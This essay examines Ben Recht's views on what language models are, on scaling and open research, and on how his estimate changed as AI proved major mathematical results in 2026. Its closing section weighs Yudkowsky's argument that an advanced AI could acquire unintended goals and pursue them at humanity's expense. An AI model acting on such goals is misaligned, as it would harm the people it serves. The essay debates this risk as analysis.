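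The zip file comparison conveys well how hard parameters are to read, but it understates what the model can do. A zip file returns exactly the book that went into it, while a language model responds to prompts that nobody has written before. Someone who had read all the training data would still want to know which patterns the model applies to a new case. Researchers can learn some of this the way Recht recommends, by changing the input and seeing what the model still gets right.

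### Whether pattern matching implies a ceiling

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) ran such an experiment with nonsense words in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*. They replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in a passage with invented strings, but kept word order, small grammatical words, endings such as "-ed" and numerals. For example, "If a state law conflicts with federal law" became "If a strith phlaint lyss with sprarb phlaint". They then asked language models to translate the result into English.

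Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the legal passage almost clause by clause, though it turned medical devices into cigarettes. Because that passage came from a published paper that the model might have seen in training, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also used a sports report on the day it appeared. Gemini translated "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" as "88 receptions for 884 yards", apparently because the numbers fit American football. It got the teams wrong and reversed one of the writer's judgments, turning seven years of "relative mediocrity" into seasons of "steady growth".

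In another test, OpenAI's o3 translated a post about whether Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw. It produced a question about MSG, the flavour enhancer, in an American shop. When the researchers restored one word, "Netherlands", the model wrote about Dutch smoked beef and otherwise matched the original almost completely. It had combined the grammar of the post with information about Dutch food.

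The hardest version replaced every content word in the legal passage with "BLANK". Gemini 3 Pro still identified the topic as federal law overriding state law. It even restored "Massachusetts", which could reflect memorization or a sensible guess, since that state lost a well-known Supreme Court case over tobacco advertising.

Most of the published evidence consists of examples like these. The researchers also scored translations of 150 passages for similarity in meaning to the originals, but they call the measure rough and have promised full results later. Such a score can stay high even when a translation turns mediocrity into growth. Agüera y Arcas works at Google, which makes Gemini.

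The study rules out the idea that a model merely looks things up. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas direct it partly against a 2025 article in *Science* by Shalizi, Gopnik and two colleagues, which they say likens models to card catalogues. Nobody can look up "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", yet in context a model rendered it as "He dragged a spare chair", where the original had "a second chair". This doesn't contradict Shalizi's own account, because smoothing is supposed to handle unfamiliar prompts, and lawyers' formulaic writing makes a legal passage easy to reconstruct. But the Dutch example is evidence against his suspicion that models learn only outward forms, because it required knowledge of food as well as grammar.

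Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas call pattern matching a "key ingredient" of intelligence and think people depend on it too. Adults who can define an even number still sometimes mistake 798 for an odd number. On this view, people do rigorous mathematics by supplementing pattern matching with notation, diagrams and language. If that's right, we can't infer much about what a model could do with similar aids from the fact that it is a pattern matcher.

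Shalizi's slides contain a more formal argument that language models are limited. A transformer is a finite-order Markov chain: its next-token probabilities depend only on a fixed number of preceding tokens, so it can't learn every pattern exactly. For example, a program that checks whether brackets match may have to remember an opening bracket from arbitrarily far back. The theorem is correct, but the limit is very high, since a chain with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000 has 10^5000 possible states. A laptop can't match brackets of unlimited depth either, because its memory is finite.

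Recht has better support for his claim that transformers often learn shortcuts that work very badly on data unlike their training data. Rogers (2026), in a talk on language processing, likewise asks why models do consistently worse on such data. This is a good reason to distrust a model on an unfamiliar task, but it doesn't show how many tasks developers can make familiar.

The training objective also doesn't settle what happens inside the model. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares next-token prediction to evolution, which selected people for survival and reproduction without making them think about reproduction whenever they do arithmetic. The comparison shows that a simple objective can produce complicated internal mechanisms, but not that it has done so in any given model.

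Shalizi points out in a footnote to his 2025 post that developers can deliberately train a model away from the distribution of its data. He says reinforcement learning from human feedback already does this to some extent, and calls the possibilities "huge". A model that imitates human text may therefore not be limited to the human level, and retrieval and synthesis describe a model that has only been pretrained better than one that has also been trained on problems with scored answers.

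Shalizi nevertheless ends his slides by firmly denying that generative AI is "original, creative, problem-solving intelligence". By Todd's dates, AI solved a problem of Millennium Prize standard six months after the talk, which makes at least the "problem-solving" part of the denial hard to maintain. Recht doesn't repeat the denial in his essay. He says what a model is made from and that it isn't a person, and both could be true of a machine that keeps improving for a long time.

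### Open research as the engine of progress

Recht's explanation of why the models improved is mostly about how researchers work. In *The World Is Something We Make*, Recht follows a 2024 essay by Donoho, *Data Science at the Singularity*, which credits advances in AI to frictionless reproducibility, including open competition on common tasks. (Recht also wrote one of the published replies, which *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024) lists.)

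Recht calls the culture of sharing code and comparing results on the same tests the "primary driver" of progress in machine learning. For example, a researcher who wants to improve a program that recognises handwritten digits can download the best public version, change one thing and score it on the same test images as everyone else. If the score rises, other groups copy the change and build on it. In his 2025 post, Recht agrees with a commenter who likened machine learning papers to advertisements for pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Readers don't need a significance test or ninety pages of robustness checks, because they can run the code and decide for themselves.

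Recht traces the history from digit recognition at Bell Labs in the 1960s through recommendation systems and image classification to protein structure prediction, which led to a Nobel Prize in chemistry. He also suggests that AI winters, the periods when funding and interest collapsed, happen when people stop sharing benchmarks and tasks. But the collapse in funding could instead be the cause, since researchers who lose their funding have less to share.

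The best-known rival explanation comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation outperform other methods by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who build in human knowledge gain a little for a while and then fall behind.

These accounts are largely compatible. The neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest in image recognition needed graphics processors fast enough to train it, but it also needed a public dataset and the contest itself. Sutton partly agrees with Recht about language models. In a 2025 interview that Rogers quotes, Sutton says that they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

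Scaling itself took research. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that models improved smoothly with size only after researchers had removed a series of bottlenecks. Individual abilities still often improve unevenly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that performance on particular tasks followed a linear scaling law only 39% of the time. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the laws as essentially a tool for dividing computing power between model size and data. Developers can use the laws to make predictions without knowing why they work, and Recht considers predictions of this kind useful but refuses to call them understanding.

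*Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) offers an explanation of the scaling law that Shalizi might like. It traces the law mainly to the data, which contain patterns to learn at every scale. A toy version ranks the patterns by usefulness, and the k-th adds k^−1.34 to the loss until the model learns it. A model with room for the first n patterns leaves a loss of about n^−0.34/0.34. With ten times the room, the remaining loss falls to 46%, the same proportional drop as in the size penalty of the 2022 formula. The drops match because the toy version borrows the formula's exponent, but it still shows how the regularities of human writing could produce a smooth curve. Bigger models would then improve by learning rarer formulas in that writing.

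### Closed development and the thousandfold hope

Recht thinks the field turned away from openness when large language models arrived. He calls the use of illegally acquired training data the technology's "original sin." The companies say this is fair use, but Recht infers from their secrecy about the data that they don't believe it. The inference is weak, since a company confident of winning in court would still have reason to hide its data from rivals. Recht says the secrecy then spread to the research, with competition and safety as the excuses, and he is right that the secrecy was a choice.

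Scaling was also profitable. *The End of AI Frontiers*, a post on a machine learning research blog, describes how Microsoft absorbed a research group into a larger division whose leaders' philosophy was "scaling, and aggressively not research". According to the post, this still makes business sense, because returns to scale are much more predictable than returns to research.

Recht concedes a lot to the scaling account when he says that outsiders have lost their influence over the technology because "small innovations on small models have no relevance or impact". By Epoch AI's estimate, progress sped up in 2024, after the leading companies had stopped publishing, which suggests that public sharing is no longer the main cause of progress. Recht could reply that a large company shares data, code and benchmarks among its own staff, so the same process continues in private. That would preserve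 his account of how researchers make progress, but it would mean that progress doesn't require openness to the public.

He hopes to reverse the situation with a fully open model as good as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. He predicts that outsiders would learn to train it 1,000 times more efficiently within months. As a precedent, he links to DAWNBench, a Stanford competition to train networks to a fixed accuracy as quickly and cheaply as possible. The precedent is only partial, because entrants in such a contest can gain speed by adding hardware as well as by finding better methods.

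Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* estimates that better algorithms improve efficiency roughly threefold a year, so a thousandfold improvement takes a little over six years. The essay adds that these improvements don't change how steeply the required compute rises with quality. If each further step in quality takes ten times as much compute as the last, a threefold efficiency gain is enough for about half a step, and a thousandfold gain is enough for three.

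*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Wilson, 2026) is more encouraging for Recht. It tests looped transformers, which pass their input through the same layers several times, and lets models grow during training by adding loops or layers. A growing model with 7.4 billion parameters matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with about a twentieth of the computation, and the savings increased with scale. This is evidence against the idea that the data alone determine the scaling exponent. It is also the kind of small innovation on fairly small models that Recht says no longer matters, yet it could matter a great deal if the savings persist in the largest models. But GPT-3 dates from 2020, and a twentyfold saving over it is far short of a thousandfold saving over Opus 4.5, whose developer had strong reasons to remove the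 easy inefficiencies already.

These savings would first require the open model. Recht doesn't count the downloadable models that many companies offer as open, because the companies release the parameters without the data and code used to produce them. He compares this to giving someone a program without its source code. He names only two projects committed to full openness, Marin and AI2, and calls both "vastly under-resourced". His Berkeley colleague Ion Stoica says a large AI project needs people, data and computing power, and Recht thinks computing power is the hard part. He proposes that supporters donate and share idle machines, and says the technology for this exists and only the collaboration is missing. The technology may be less ready than he says, because training a large model requires machines to exchange a lot of data, and machines scattered among many owners do this far more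 slowly than chips in a single data centre.

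## How his view has changed since ChatGPT

Recht wants an open model as good as Opus 4.5 because he now thinks very highly of what such models can do. His own statements, the clearest from autumn 2026, are the best evidence that his estimate has risen since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Recht disliked the industry's talk before that admission. In *The Banal Evil of AI Safety*, Recht (2025) wrote that AI safety developers' "general blindness" to what harm might mean was "unforgivable". He was mocking their story of a machine that kills people because it was told to make paperclips. He was judging the developers, so greater model capability would not make his criticism false.

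### From May to November 2026

In *The Rationality of the Language Machines* (7 May 2026), Recht called language models "incredible at making code faster" and said they beat every autotuning tool he had tried. (An autotuner runs many versions of a program and keeps the fastest.) He thought much less of them as advisers. He wrote that taking a chatbot's advice on how to run a life or a business was "closer to a magic eight ball than to a linear program", which is a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve exactly. Even when people asked for answers in the logical form of software or mathematics, he found baffling mistakes "vexingly common", though increasingly hard to spot.

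A coding agent can score its work by running the program and timing it, then try again, but business advice has no such measure. In the May essay, Recht also says that developers improve language models against benchmarks by "blindly optimizing without understanding". So by May he had most of the explanation he would give in September, but he had not applied it to famous problems in mathematics.

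Between May and October, AI started to solve problems that mathematicians had expected to solve themselves. On 26 October, Recht wrote that machine learning is "more amazing than I ever imagined". In the same post, he told readers that a downloadable model, run with suitable open software, was "probably good enough for 99% of your work". In November, he conceded that automated coding had arrived.

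### "Applied Pure Mathematics"

In the second week of September, OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine, roughly, whether a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by these equations always stays smooth. An internal OpenAI model found that a flow can lose its smoothness if an outside force acts on the fluid, because the speed at some point can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up.

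According to Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, the announcement came a day after the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a similar result for the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. Buckmaster had found it with Levent Alpöge, and he accused OpenAI of serious misconduct.

In *Applied Pure Mathematics* (18 September 2026), Recht wrote that the jump from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, to the Millennium problems was "much shorter than I expected". He attributes this to the way mathematics trains people to do well on tests. A gifted child takes a college entrance exam at seven, wins an olympiad gold medal at fourteen and gets full marks on the hardest undergraduate contest at nineteen. Developers can train a machine on the same kind of problem, and with "the right ingredients and computational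 resources" it can solve much harder ones. He suggests that the Millennium problems are themselves "humanity's final math exam".

He thinks understanding is something else, and his example comes from compressed sensing, a field he worked in early in his career. A camera normally records a full image and then compresses it to a JPEG, which throws away much of what it measured. Researchers in compressed sensing asked whether the camera could take only as many measurements as the JPEG has bytes. Their theorems relied on assumptions that nobody could verify, or on impractical equipment, so engineers could never work out from them exactly what to build. But the theorems gave researchers a shared sense of what was possible, which led to faster MRI scans.

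The same mathematics also produced puzzles that had little to do with cameras or scanners, and researchers wrote dozens of papers solving them and forgot the original problem. Recht calls this "open problem culture" and considers it corrosive because people race to scoop each other for trophies. He regards the Navier–Stokes problem as such a puzzle and says he "didn't learn anything about fluid dynamics" from OpenAI's solution.

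He is surely right about water in a pipe. Water is made of molecules and its speed can't become infinite, so blow-up happens only where the equations have stopped describing the fluid. The force that causes it need not occur in nature either. But engineers use these equations every day, so knowing that they can fail, and how, is worthwhile. Compressed sensing itself drew on branches of pure mathematics that had no obvious connection with MRI scanners. Ten days was not long enough to tell whether anyone would find a use for the new proof.

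### Whether he could have said it earlier

Recht admits that his explanation makes sense "with the benefit of hindsight". But its distinction between proof and understanding was in print five months earlier, so he didn't need to invent it to explain away an embarrassing result. In April, David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine learning company, argued in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) that AI could "destroy mathematics and barely touch it". He opens with William Thurston's remark that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, "Not theorems, by themselves." He then describes his own best theorem, which he never wrote up. He had announced it in a note on the last slide of a conference talk, and because he had claimed the result, nobody else had an incentive to write it up.

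The claim that olympiad skill would carry over to research was much less common. In July 2025, just after AI systems had reached gold-medal scores at the olympiad, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt (2025) asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not." He pointed out that olympiad contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He said the likely obstacles were long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, but that some or all of them might soon be overcome.

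Others were still confident a year later. In *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, Schneier and Rafi (2026) accepted that AI was producing "stunning" results at the level of PhD researchers, but called the models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". Schneier reposted the essay on 28 August, about two weeks before the Navier–Stokes announcement.

One of Litt's obstacles shows how much people could have predicted. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and a computer can score a mathematical proof written in Lean, a language that lets it check every step. Anyone who noticed this in 2025 had good reason to expect AI to succeed at mathematics before most other kinds of research. But that argument doesn't predict when, and it was the speed that surprised Recht. His explanation doesn't predict the timing either. If the models had failed for another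 ten years, he could have said that they lacked the right ingredients.

The comparison with exams also overlooks that the person who sets an exam question knows it has an answer and that a good student can reach it in the time allowed. Nobody knew either of these things about the Navier–Stokes problem. Recht could widen "exam" to mean any question whose answer people can check, but much of science and engineering would then count as an exam, and his explanation would predict many more surprises.

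### Hundreds of open problems, then the Riemann hypothesis

The next surprise came less than three weeks later, on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) tallies their contents.

| OpenAI's October release | Number or share |
| --- | --- |
| Open problems given to the model | About 4,000 |
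| Problems with a released result | 372 (about 9%) |
| Of these, solved in full | 63% |
| Solved in special cases | 27% |
| Settled by a counterexample | 78 (21%) |
| With a complete machine-checked proof | 42% |
| Proofs withdrawn by 10 October | 3 |
| Proofs repaired by 10 October | 14 |

The 9% rate is well below the 45% that OpenAI had given in an earlier announcement, but all 4,000 problems were open, so no human had solved any of them. The small share of counterexamples also matters, because a machine can sometimes find a counterexample by trying many candidates, whereas a general proof has to cover every case. Leech and colleagues estimated that a result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000. For the problems the model did solve, Litt's contrast between an hour and a half and several months mostly no longer held.

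One paper is about equations such as y² = x³ − 2, which has a solution in whole numbers, x = 3 and y = 5, and also solutions in fractions, such as x = 129/100 and y = 383/1000. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications, whether it has a whole-number solution. They couldn't settle the same question for fractions because nobody had found a suitable way to pick out the whole numbers from among the fractions. The model's 62-page proof avoids this step, though it depends on two other new results from the same release.

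The most striking result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis says that these real parts all equal 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in thin, narrowing regions near 0 and 1. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8 and therefore, by symmetry, that none has a real part below 1/8. This limits the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^24, the error is at most about 10^21 in a count of about 1.8 × 10^22. The full Riemann hypothesis would cut the possible error to roughly x^(1/2), or 10^12.

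How the model did this is good evidence for Recht's view that language models work by retrieval and synthesis. Leech and colleagues report that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But synthesis can evidently achieve a great deal. The mathematician Frank Calegari said that "no one ever imagined" anyone would prove such a result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

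The Riemann hypothesis itself remained unproven for another six weeks. On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Litt's "Obviously not" dated from sixteen months earlier. The newsletter Understanding AI covered the proof in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

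Reading the proof at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months. This is a very clear case of proof without understanding, and it supports Recht's distinction. The gap between proof and understanding may not last, however. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed a version posted on 25 November that has 76,000 lines, which would take about 21 hours to read at the same rate.

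### Work without an answer key

Recht says that a great mathematician's talents beyond solving set problems "certainly aren't benchmarkable", and he asks mathematicians to explain what those talents are. Until they do, it is hard to tell whether machines lack them. Much paid work has no answer key, so it can partly test his explanation.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients have paid for. People judge whether each result is at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

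If machines excel at mathematics because a computer can check the answers, they should improve more slowly at work that only people can judge. They may have, but the score on the index still rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. Recht could reply that the index is also a benchmark, and that developers can train a model on human judgments too. That would save his explanation, but it would broaden the idea of a test to cover a good part of the economy. A better reply would be that a client has already decided what to make and written the brief, so the index doesn't measure whether an agent can choose a project worth doing.

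The best agent still fell short on nearly six in ten projects. That is hard to reconcile with Recht's remark that an open model can handle 99% of his readers' work, unless he means the model can help with most parts of a job while a person stays in charge.

### How Aaronson and Yudkowsky read the results

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson sees the machines' success in mathematics as a bigger change than Recht does. In a 4 December blog post introducing Mark Braverman's *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), he wrote of "our post-superhuman-theorem-prover world". Colleagues had asked him to advertise a survey on how one of the field's two main conferences should adapt to this change. "Superhuman" is a fair word given the October counts, since no mathematician has ever settled hundreds of open problems across the subject in a few hours each.

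Aaronson describes the power to decide which mathematics is interesting as "a final stronghold" for human mathematicians. Recht thinks such judgments were always the valuable part of mathematics and the race to prove theorems was a distraction. They roughly agree about what is left for people to do, but Aaronson thinks mathematicians have lost much more.

Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, dislikes the question "What will happen to mathematics?" because it turns mathematicians into spectators. He would rather they ask what they want to happen. His objection is very close to Recht's complaint about inevitability, and he also fully accepts how strong the machines have become. Recht took a similar position in his October post, praising the technology while denying that its future was fixed.

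Recht's rejection of doom is harder to separate from his estimate of what machines can do. He writes that the right response to the Navier–Stokes result is not "insanely long posts about how Eliezer Yudkowsky was right". Yudkowsky has warned for many years that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, most recently in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares. Yudkowsky's case requires at least that machines will far surpass people, possibly very fast, and that a machine made by current methods will end up with goals nobody intended and pursue them at our expense.

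The mathematics supports the first claim. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky argued that the distance between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny on the full scale of possible minds, which suggests that an improving machine might cross it quickly. On a related question, Paul Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records that Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance to AI winning olympiad gold by 2025, while Christiano gave about 8%. Neither expected it, but the gold-level scores of 2025 favour Yudkowsky's forecast by at least two to one. Recht's own surprise at how short the next step was also supports the claim.

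A proof of the Riemann hypothesis provides almost no evidence about the second claim. Alpöge gave Claude a problem, and Claude helped him solve it. Recht can therefore accept every theorem and still deny that the machines will turn on us. But he was wrong about how far they were from solving the hardest problems in mathematics, and that should make him less confident about which dangerous abilities they will lack. He doesn't make this adjustment in his November essays on doom.
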